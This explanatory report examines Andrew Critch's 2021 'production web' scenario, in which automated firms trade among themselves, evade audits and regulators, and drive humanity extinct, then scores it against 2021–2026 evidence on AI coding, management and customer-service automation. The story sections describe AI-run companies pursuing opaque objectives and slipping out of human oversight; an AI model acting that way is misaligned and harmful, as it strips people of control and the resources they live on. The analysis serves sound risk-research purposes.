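# The 2021 production web story compared with automated firms and trade between AI agents

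## The 2021 stories and the process they describe

The production web is a hypothetical network of automated companies that trade with each other and need no input from outside the network. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay posted on 31 March 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The essay contains four versions of one short story. In each version, companies hand more and more of their work to software, the automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, people lose the ability to stop them, and humanity dies out.

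"Multipolar" refers to a world with many powerful actors rather than a single dominant one. That was an unusual setting for a story about extinction. Critch and Russell noted in *TASRA* (2023), a later taxonomy of the largest risks from AI, that most research on those risks had looked at one advanced AI system with the wrong goals. The production web story has no such system, and nobody in it wants extinction.

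### The four versions

In Version 1a, companies automate management first. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology firms use it to build "management assistants", programs that read a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and takes over even some chief executives' jobs, and companies that hold back from using it start to fall behind.

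The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals, so they form a small economy among themselves. It includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, plus a new kind of "precision manufacturer" whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Once these companies can together supply everything they need, the production web exists. One member develops an "engineer assistant" that writes software, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, robots and programs have replaced every human worker at most of the companies in the web. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

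At first, this is a good time for everyone else, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But to avoid waiting for banks, the companies now pay each other in purely digital currencies, so auditors have no ordinary payments to trace. Roughly speaking, each company aims to maximize production in its industry. Its actual objective is encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody can read, left over from the years when developers tuned the software for good business results. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The courts are no help, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the facilities are everywhere and heavily defended, and they supply most of what people live on. The companies no longer need to please anyone.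 Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, dwindle until nobody can survive.

Version 1b automates the work in a different order. The algorithm writes code from engineers' plain-language instructions, so engineers automate their own jobs first. Companies still have to bargain with customers and other firms, and some use the coding software to build negotiation software. Management comes late, when a company already inside the web builds a "manager assistant" that decides what to build next and passes the orders to the coding software. From there the text is the same as 1a's.

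In 1c the older institutions resist more. Some banks automate and keep the web's business. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies and their banks spend, how the spending serves their objectives, and how those objectives benefit society. Then a few countries offer looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would take a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, and no shutdown happens.

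Version 1d is much faster and stranger. On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin and, to get it into circulation, gives away software that bargains in ordinary language. Developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run as programs. These DAOs search the web for profitable business relationships, broker them by email and take a cut in GasCoin. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Better bargaining earns more GasCoin, so the DAOs buy computing power for experiments, and by day 90 many can predict very reliably how human institutions, including the stock market, will react. Some run anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150 DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

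After that the story moves from deals to construction. Work on mines and fortified facilities begins within the first six months. One DAO, rich from the stock market, buys control of major real estate companies and starts giving away solar-powered houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of month 12, to public delight. At the start of year two a news site announces that a DAO has brokered worldwide nuclear disarmament, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them. Three DAOs then begin to cover the planet with factories that build factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. The DAOs divide the Earth into three sectors to avoid fighting over it, and the last lines again repeat those of 1a nearly word for word.

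### Why he told it four times

The versions differ in which jobs are automated first, who handles the money, how strongly governments respond, and whether the process takes years or months. In all of them, automation increases and human control declines, while cheap goods make resistance look unreasonable and nobody can tell what the companies' objectives are. By the time people see the problem clearly, they can no longer do anything about it. Critch varied the details so that readers would focus on the process, which leads to the same outcome whoever carries out each step, rather than on which company or machine does the damage. The fast version is also useful because machines make most of the decisions in it, so a computer scientist can specify more of it in technical terms.

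Critch wrote all four versions and their endings, though, so their agreement illustrates his claim but doesn't test it. He offers a modest argument for the claim, which is that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because they already find the market pressure in the background realistic.

He calls such a process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, and his everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep heading for the restaurant and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front, who choose the route for the others, can change several times on the way and the group still gets to dinner.

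A process can be agent-agnostic without being robust. In a relay team of equally good runners, it doesn't matter who runs which leg, but the race ends if one runner drops out. The production web is supposed to have both properties. If one company refuses to automate, the others carry on without it (robustness), and the result is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first (agent-agnosticism). Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, described agent-agnosticism in terms of roles. He explained the outcome by looking at the relation between producers and consumers, and at monopolies, regulators and unions, before looking at what any particular firm did.

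In Critch's phrase, "agent" covers anyone or anything that acts, such as a walker, a bank, a government or a program. "AI agent" is a narrower term for an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, such as a browser, email or a payment account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar description, in which a user often states the goal in plain language and the tools include memory, a computer interface and a web browser. The description in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes delegating tasks to other agents, which matters for any network of machines that trade.

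There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 products. To be included, a system had to make consequential decisions without continuous input, break a broad objective into smaller ones, act on its surroundings as well as talk, and handle vague instructions. The practical tests included making at least three tool calls without help and having write access to a computer. The DAOs in 1d, which browse, send emails and close deals, would easily meet these criteria.

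Critch also applies the RAAP concept to war. The same essay has two stories about a "flash war", in which two countries watch each other's arsenals and threaten annihilation in return for any attack. Computers retaliate automatically in one story, and people retaliate under public orders in the other. A false alarm kills everyone in both, because the result comes from the practice of deterring large threats with large threats, which continues when people replace the computers. Critch doesn't think all RAAPs are bad. He would welcome one that protected society, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks.

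### Competition as a control loop

A robust process needs a mechanism to keep it on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Critch calls this mechanism a control loop, and in the production web it is competitive pressure to produce. A company that makes things faster and more cheaply wins orders and grows, while slower companies lose orders until they copy it or close. If one board keeps its human managers on principle, its customers move to a rival, and the economy automates at much the same pace.

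Critch and Russell later described the pressure on companies to automate their own work and to deal with other automated companies, because those deals close sooner. The preference for automated partners turns many separate companies into a closed network. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) illustrates this step with an adaptation of the story. An automated steelmaker asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore. Most need hours or days to prepare a quote, because salespeople have to check stock and talk to a manager. A few have software that answers at once. Delays cost money, and within months the steelmaker buys only from suppliers that answer at once, though no one decided to exclude those that rely on people.

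If the loop is real, Critch can predict that machines will end up managing the money without knowing whether banks will automate or lose their customers to digital currencies. The same reasoning applies to managers and engineers.

It is also the easiest part of the argument to attack. One reviewer, who considers the essay among the most important ever written on the subject, was unconvinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. Both would certainly slow the loop down, but whether they would stop it depends on whether they last, which the essay doesn't discuss.

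### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch gives two accounts of why humanity would die out if one of the stories came true. In the agent-focused account, many agents cause the extinction together, each playing a significant part and none mainly responsible. In the agent-agnostic account, competitive pressure to increase production causes it by creating processes that first exclude people from control and then eliminate them. He doesn't think anyone has to choose between the accounts, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body without contradicting each other.

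The accounts do point to different remedies. Someone who focuses on agents will try to ensure that every agent, human or machine, has a strong enough preference against marginalizing or killing off people, while someone who focuses on the process will try to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and get companies to cooperate more. Critch wants both, but he uses the restaurant example partly to argue for the process approach, which has been neglected. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one hungry person to leave their friends. Similarly, aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company might be harder than changing the conditions they all work under, and might not be enough anyway.

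He acknowledges that this remedy is unfinished. Someone would still have to work out how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what people in that industry would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative. In the comments under the essay, other researchers objected that companies whose AI systems really did what their owners wanted would never reach the story's ending.

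### Forerunners, retellings and dates

Critch credits several predecessors for the idea of an economy without people. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called it an "ascended economy". His essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a small production web in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade forever without a human customer. Alexander thought such a loop would form only by accident, since every company exists, directly or indirectly, to satisfy some human demand. The largest difference between the two accounts is that Critch attributes the loop to competition.

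*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) supplied the idea of structural risk, in which the danger comes from the situation and would stay about the same if any one actor behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Critch complains that they pay little attention to the control loops that keep such situations going. He also mentions Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which automatic factories keep producing after a war and the survivors cannot shut them down. These factories resemble the ones at the end of 1d.

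Critch and Russell's later version changes the story a little. The companies pursue a blend of profit, size, market share and social status instead of simply maximizing production, a blend the software has learned by imitating human business leaders. The web also now includes freight companies. The ending is less certain, too. In the best case, people manage a shutdown that causes decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. In the worst, they fight the companies or die out before they can organize a defense.

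None of the four 2021 versions gives a calendar date or a probability. Three begin "someday", and 1d counts from an undated day 1. Critch said he took no position on how fast such a story could play out in reality. He put numbers on the general idea three and a half years later, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). There he gives a 50 percent chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do all human work) and die out as a result. He places four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

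Those figures may not apply to the 2021 essay, because by 2024 Critch expected the process to depend heavily on people who are content to see machines replace humanity, an attitude he calls successionism. Such people play no part in the original stories. The stories describe a sequence of steps, ten by this report's count, and each can be checked against the real economy.

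## How to score a story without dates or probabilities

Critch gave no dates or probabilities for his stories, so a reader who wants to check them has to break them into steps, decide what each step would look like in the real economy, and then look for it.

A match with the early steps doesn't show that the later ones will happen. Critch chose his ending in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) remarked in *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year scenario that appeared four months after Critch's essay, that most authors start from an ending and arrange the story to reach it, while reality runs forward from the present.

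### The ten links

The links below roughly follow Version 1a, although there the web becomes self-contained before its companies switch to digital currencies.

| Link | In the stories | What would show it in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A general tool that handles language and planning | Management, coding or bargaining software | Firms can buy software that takes a goal in plain language, plans the steps and carries them out |
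| 2. Automation of jobs inside firms | Managers or engineers go first, then nearly everyone | Software does work that employees did before, in many occupations |
| 3. Competitive pressure to automate | Firms that hold back fall behind | Firms that automate take orders or market share from firms that don't |
| 4. Companies without human decision-makers | Boards look on while software runs the firm | Software sets prices, buys, sells and hires, and no person signs off |
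| 5. Deals at machine speed | Automated firms close deals sooner, so they trade with each other | Software on both sides settles terms faster than people could |
| 6. Money that moves without people | Digital currencies or automated banks | Software holds funds and spends them, and no person approves each payment |
| 7. Self-contained production | The web needs nothing from outside | A group of automated firms gets nearly all its inputs, labor included, from its own members |
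| 8. Regulators and courts losing track | Audits yield little, and the law finds no harm | Authorities try to trace or stop what an automated firm does, and fail |
| 9. Drift of the companies' objectives | Nobody can tell what the companies are aiming at | Firms' software pursues ends that the owners didn't choose and can't correct |
| 10. Loss of resources people need | Farmland, water and oxygen dwindle | Automated production leaves people with too little of something they live on |

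Each link describes a change without specifying who causes it. Link 6, for example, covers both the digital currencies in 1a and the automated banks in 1c. The order of the links is also flexible, since it differs in 1b and 1d.

Link 7 is the easiest to quantify. Closure is the share of inputs, including labor, that a group of firms gets from its own members. If a group of automated firms spends $100 million a year on materials, services and wages, and $4 million of that goes to other members of the group, its closure is 4 percent. The production web in the stories has a closure of 100 percent.

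### Verdicts and levels of delegation

A link has *appeared* if it occurs in ordinary business at a scale that shows in statistics or company accounts. It has *appeared in part* if it occurs only in pilots, experiments or a few sectors. It has *not appeared* if it could have shown up by December 2026 but hasn't. A link is *not yet testable* if it depends on earlier links that aren't in place.

The last of these could easily be overused, because a sympathetic scorer might put every missing link there. It applies only where the scorer can name the earlier link that is missing. In the stories, for example, the companies stop caring about customers once they no longer need any. Nobody can test this while every company still has to sell things to people.

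"AI is buying things" can mean very different arrangements, so purchases also need a scale. For example, at delegation level 1, software advises a bakery owner which mill to buy flour from. At level 2, the owner approves an order and the software places it. At level 3, the owner lets the software choose the mill and spend up to $5,000 a week. At level 4, the mill uses software too, and the two programs agree on a price without anyone at either business approving the deal.

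The production web depends on level 4. Programs have traded with each other at that level on stock exchanges for decades, but it would be new in steel, freight or construction, where firms bargain over quality, delivery and who pays when something goes wrong.

Confusing the levels can make a missed prediction look correct. The software company Salesforce attributed about 20 percent of the world's online holiday sales in 2025, or $262 billion, to the influence of AI and agents. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, from the publishers of an annual review of the industry, separates influence, where a model helps someone decide, from purchases that an agent completes. Influence is level 1, and completed purchases were still a small fraction of sales. The same publishers had predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5 percent of its online sales from purchases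 completed by agents, and that advertising spending on AI agents would reach $5 billion. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this a miss because the publishers could establish neither figure. If they had counted influenced sales, the first half of the prediction would have looked like an easy success.

### How others have graded such forecasts

The first problem in grading a narrative is deciding what it predicted. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), one grader listed everything in the years 2022 to 2024 of Kokotajlo's scenario that read as a meaningful prediction, even a remark that "the hype is building". An AI model then tried the same task and listed 29 predictions. The grader accepted 23 of them, including two that the grader had missed.

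The ten links have the same weakness, because another reader might divide Critch's stories into six steps or twenty. Splitting the early steps more finely could make the record look much better. A total such as "five out of ten" therefore means very little, and the verdicts on individual links matter more.

The grader gave each prediction 0 to 2 points for correctness and a difficulty rating from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Of 35 predictions, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were fully right, but only seven of the sixteen for 2024 were. Every wrong prediction had a difficulty of at least 3, and specific technical claims seemed to the grader to have done better than claims about society. This is a bad sign for links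 8 to 10, which come last and are mostly about society.

Kokotajlo at least attached a year to each event. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Holden Karnofsky, describes the closest precedent for scoring undated predictions. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made in their nonfiction. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This method can't be used for the production web story, because Critch's essay has no dated predictions to average.

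Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. If those cases count as failures, the figures drop to 35, 40 and 28 percent. Counting only the hard predictions changes the comparison more. Asimov did slightly better on these than overall, while Heinlein got one right and sixteen wrong. Karnofsky concedes that there is no benchmark for a good score, and that readers have to look at the predictions and judge how hard they were.

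A scenario with dates can be scored differently, by comparing its pace with that of real events. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, predicts the course of AI development through 2027, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast reality is moving compared with it. A multiplier of 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The authors, grading their own work, got about 0.65 for the measurable predictions. They averaged over categories so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the result. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They graded the qualitative predictions in prose, with comments such as "this seems correct", and found most of them on pace.

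*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier assessment by someone else, covered only the predictions for mid-2025 and put progress about one month behind the scenario. Both assessments can be fair, since they cover different predictions and months. But calculating a multiplier requires a timeline in the story, and only 1d has one.

State of AI Report (2026) has the strictest rules. It writes each prediction as a named event with a threshold and a deadline of about a year, never edits the wording afterward, and publishes a reason with every grade. Since 2018 it has graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a score of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. The report grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Bad timing explains many of the misses. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese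 and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. It scored this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. Something graded "not appeared" in December 2026 could likewise appear a few years later.

### Hindsight, loose matching and choice of examples

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was likely all along. In an experiment from *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judging in hindsight put the probability of an outcome at about 61 percent on average, compared with about 50 percent when asked to judge as if they didn't yet know the outcome.

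This bias works in two directions for the production web. Software that can plan and converse is so ordinary in 2026 that link 1 looks like a safe guess, although Critch wrote twenty months before the release of ChatGPT. The same familiarity can also make the rest of the story seem bound to follow. Going back to the 2021 wording and setting a threshold for each link before collecting cases reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the thresholds above date from 2026, when much of the evidence was already common knowledge.

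Loose matching is harder to notice, since a story can broadly resemble what happened and still get many details wrong. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. That description is fair for a text that got a little over half its predictions right, but a reader might assume the share was much higher.

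Even a forecaster with good reason to be exact can misjudge whether events match a prediction. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger who had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year saw AI prove dozens of theorems and concluded that the prediction had clearly failed. On a closer look, the case was more ambiguous, because the prediction was about getting a paper into a journal, which is different from proving theorems.

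The choice of examples can do as much damage. Journalists write about the one shop that an AI runs and seldom about the thousands that people run, so a collection of news stories will make almost any link look well advanced. Karnofsky faced a similar problem with futurists, because the famous ones may be famous for their lucky guesses, so he picked three authors whose fame came from fiction, and Arb excluded the fiction from the scoring. The best protection for the links is to start with a total, such as all online sales or all firms in an industry, and work out what share the striking cases make up. Outside checking also helps. Arb offered $5 for every cell of its tables that a reader got it to correct, and *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, which follows 53 predictions, invites complaints about grades that look too generous or too harsh.

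### Why early hits say little

Suppose that each of the ten links has a probability of 0.8, and that the links are independent. The probability of all ten is then

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about one in nine. Now suppose the first three have certainly happened. Seven remain, and 0.8⁷ is about 0.21. Three confirmed links have doubled the probability of the whole story, and it is still much more likely to fail than to come true. (Nobody has measured these probabilities. They only show how the arithmetic works.)

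Critch can reasonably reply that the links aren't independent. If competition drives all of them, a world that has some is more likely to have the others. In the extreme case where they all happen together or not at all, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8. He could add that most links can come about in more than one way. If a link has two independent routes, each with a probability of 0.8, it fails only when both fail, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each link then has a probability of 0.96, and the probability of all ten is about 0.66, even if the links are independent of each other.

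So the conjunction argument is only as strong as the assumption that each link has a single route. That assumption is false for money, since the stories describe more than one route to it. It is more plausible for link 7, because the web needs factories, mines and power plants that run without people, whoever builds them.

The other reason for caution is that many events are likely whether or not Critch is right. The rival explanation is ordinary automation, in which firms buy better software because it saves money and people stay in charge. What matters is how much more probable an event is under the story than under ordinary automation. This is the likelihood ratio:

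likelihood ratio = P(event, if the story is right) ÷ P(event, if automation is ordinary).

If the story is right, payment systems for AI agents have a probability of, say, 0.9. They are nearly as likely under ordinary automation, say 0.8, because shops and card companies would like to sell to people who use agents. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. A group of firms that trade only among themselves might not be visible yet even if the story is right, so its probability is, say, 0.5. Under ordinary automation such a group would be bizarre, because firms exist to sell to people, so its probability is, say, 0.02. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.02, or 25.

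A reader uses a ratio by multiplying it by the odds they gave the story beforehand. A 10 percent chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. Payment systems for agents raise that chance to about 11 percent, and firms trading only among themselves would raise it to about 74 percent. Five separate pieces of evidence as weak as the payment systems would raise it only to about 17 percent, and to less if all five came from the same wave of new software, as they probably would.

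Failing to find a closed group of firms can also be evidence. With the same numbers, the probability of finding none is 0.5 under the story and 0.98 under ordinary automation, a ratio of about 0.5, which halves the story's odds. But the figure of 0.5 assumes a date by which such a group should have appeared. If a believer in the story expected only a 3 percent chance of one by the end of 2026, and a skeptic expected 0.1 percent, the ratio would be 0.97 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.97, and finding none would barely change the odds. Critch gave no dates, so either reading is possible, and the absence of such a group can't yet count much against link 7.

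### A separate ledger for the process claim

The links are parts of the individual stories. Critch's larger claim, that competition drives the economy to the same result whoever takes each step, needs to be scored separately because evidence against a story can leave this process claim unaffected. For example, if software replaced purchasing clerks long before it replaced managers or engineers, versions 1a and 1b would both have the order wrong. This would hardly weaken the process claim, since a RAAP can take many routes.

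This tolerance makes the claim hard to refute. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch writes that it doesn't matter how or when governments and banks fall behind, as long as they "eventually" do, and no date can contradict "eventually". The State of AI Report lowers a prediction's grade when it gets the trend right but the company wrong, whereas for a RAAP the wrong company isn't an error. A determined reader could take almost any business news as a step along one route or another. But if every event is equally probable whether or not the process exists, every likelihood ratio is 1 and no event is evidence for or against the process.

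A claim without dates or probabilities can still be scored if we state beforehand what would count against it, and we can work out most of that from Critch's definitions. If competitive pressure is the control loop, firms that leave decisions to people should lose business to firms that don't. It would count against the claim if firms in a competitive industry kept human decision-makers, or brought them back after automating, and maintained their market share and profits for several years. Those firms would need rivals that had automated, because a monopoly can survive even if it is slow, which makes its survival weak evidence against the claim.

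A firm's reasons for keeping people matter as well. If it rehires people because its software kept making expensive mistakes, it is responding to competition as Critch would expect, and for now competition favors people. That is only weak evidence against him, though it gets stronger each year that the software improves and the people stay. Strong evidence would be a firm that keeps its people even though software could do the job as well for less money, and doesn't suffer for it.

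Robustness can also fail if a large company gives up automated negotiation and its rivals follow its example instead of taking its customers, because one participant's exit would then have changed the course of the process. Agent-agnosticism would be in doubt if the outcome depended on who was in charge, for example if cooperatives, or firms in countries with strong unions, kept people in control for many years while selling in the same markets as everyone else. Version 1c also implies that if a country required a named person to approve every large deal, business should drift to countries with looser rules until the strict country gave way or lost importance. If such a rule lasted without that drift, it would be evidence against the process.

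The story gains support if holdouts lose orders to automated rivals, competitors move in when a firm withdraws, or strict countries relax their rules to win business back. Ordinary automation would produce some of these outcomes too, so they should count for less, as the early links do. These tests don't require self-contained production, so evidence from 2024 to 2026 can already bear on them.

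## How far AI has taken over coding, management, customer service and supply planning

In version 1a managers hand over their jobs before engineers do, while in version 1b engineers go first. The record of more than five years of business since 2021 is enough to mostly settle which order is right, and to score link 1 (a general tool that handles language and planning) and link 2 (automation of jobs inside firms).

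### Who writes the code and who steers it

AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by fall 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review this code. Google finished one complicated code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier.

Other companies count differently, so their figures are hard to compare with Google's. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* collects several. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI generated 20 to 30 percent of the code in some projects. Meta wanted 55 percent of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted" by the end of that year, a loose target, since assistance could mean a single suggested function or the whole change. Anthropic measures output per person instead. According to its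 *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's engineers in mid-2026 shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. They are unlikely to have made eight times as much progress, because the amount of code doesn't show how useful it is.

None of these numbers measures control well. An engineer can type one sentence and get back 500 lines, and nearly all of the change then counts as the software's work. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a figure that comes closer to measuring control. In October 2026, AI wrote most of its production code, yet a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved.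 Only the remaining 12 percent or so of changes resemble Version 1b.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two accounts are compatible, because software can help a great deal with designing and debugging a model while engineers still redirect most of what it does.

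OpenAI has released more detail on how the work is divided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the running time of its coding agents with the working time of its research staff. Before June 2026, the agents' total was the smaller of the two. By mid-August it was 3.1 eight-hour agent days for every human workday, and the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. (Running time is a generous measure, because an agent that spends eight hours on a wrong idea adds a full day to the total.)

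The company also used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and how long each would have taken a person. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that by November agents were finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They still failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after training.

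All of this evidence comes from companies that build the models, employ people who enjoy using them and have plenty of computing power. Their figures are closer to an upper limit for the rest of the economy than to an average. The figures may also go out of date quickly. In November, METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

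### A program rewritten in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in a language called Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler catches many common memory errors before a program runs. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude translated the roughly 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

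To read every line in eleven days (264 hours), the supervisor would have had to read about 2,000 lines an hour without sleeping, so most of the supervision must have been something other than reading. This is possible in a port because the old program already defines the right answer for almost any input. An engineer can run the same tests on both versions and look only at the places where they differ, but will overlook any differences the tests miss.

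The job also left out the hardest part of engineering, since nobody had to decide what Bun should do. Most software work has no finished program to copy, so the engineer has to notice when the agent has built the wrong thing. That may be part of why DeepMind's 88 percent is so high. Sumner wasn't a neutral observer, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

Even with those allowances, this is a very clear example of link 1. One person gave software a goal, and the software worked through half a million lines to reach it.

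### Software that supervises and software that decides

Management covers both supervising workers (such as drawing up shifts, assigning tasks and rating performance) and deciding what the company should do. AI has taken over these two kinds of work to very different degrees.

Many firms use software to supervise workers, a practice called algorithmic management. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The survey asked mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 percent of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. About two thirds of the managers had some worry about the tools, such as not being able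 to follow their logic or not knowing who was accountable for a bad decision.

The 90 percent figure doesn't show that Version 1a has come true, because the threshold is low. A program that records working hours counts, and such programs are much older than AI models that can converse. Apparel Group, a retailer based in Dubai, is closer to the management assistant in 1a. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) reports that the company's shift scheduling, pricing and restocking now run autonomously across 85 brands and 2,500 stores. Even there, people still decide whether to open a store.

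Surveys on strategy mostly measure attitudes. SAP, which sells business software, commissioned a survey of 300 American executives at large companies in early 2025. In that survey, 44 percent said they would override a decision they had already planned if AI advised otherwise, and 38 percent said they would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. Those who would trust AI with decisions may never have let it make one. *The State of AI* (2025), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, covered actual use. It found that 23 percent of respondents said their organization was scaling up AI agents somewhere, but no more than 10 percent said so for any single business function.

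Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that comparable worldwide data on which tasks firms delegate to AI don't exist yet. They also warn against treating a firm's use of AI tools as proof that it has delegated anything important, a mistake that a quick reading of the OECD survey could lead readers to make.

OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction in August 2026. People at the company set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI is a useful case because a company so keen on agents would probably be early to let them make plans.

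### Customer service at Klarna and Salesforce

Customer service plays only a small part in the stories, but companies have published some of their boldest numbers about it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an AI assistant in early 2024. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time employees. It also said customers now solved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and were as satisfied as with human staff.

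Software that handles two thirds of customer service chats removes less than two thirds of the work if those chats are the quicker ones. Suppose that out of every three chats, two are simple and would take an employee 5 minutes each, while the third takes 20. Automating the two simple chats removes 10 of the 30 minutes, or one third of the labor. The remaining employees have a harder job because the easy cases no longer reach them.

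In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that a customer could always reach one. It added them for the cases its AI assistant handled badly and left the rest to the assistant. The assistant's workload kept growing, although many news stories treated the hiring as a retreat from AI. By November 2025, according to Klarna, the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million.

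Salesforce made a similar correction without a hiring drive. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in the summer of 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells those agents, so announcing the cut also advertised its product. In December The Information reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models and were relying more on fixed rules. One customer, the home security company Vivint, had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't, and the problem was fixed with an ordinary automatic trigger.

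Neither firm is typical. In October 2025, the research company Gartner asked 321 customer service leaders whether AI had led them to reduce staff, and only 20 percent said it had. A larger share were serving more customers with the same number of people. That is still automation in the sense of link 2, since software does work that a firm would once have hired someone to do, but it doesn't much resemble the stories, in which the workers leave.

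### From sales data to an order

Restocking software has the narrower task of working out how much to buy today. For example, a shop might order ground coffee once a week.

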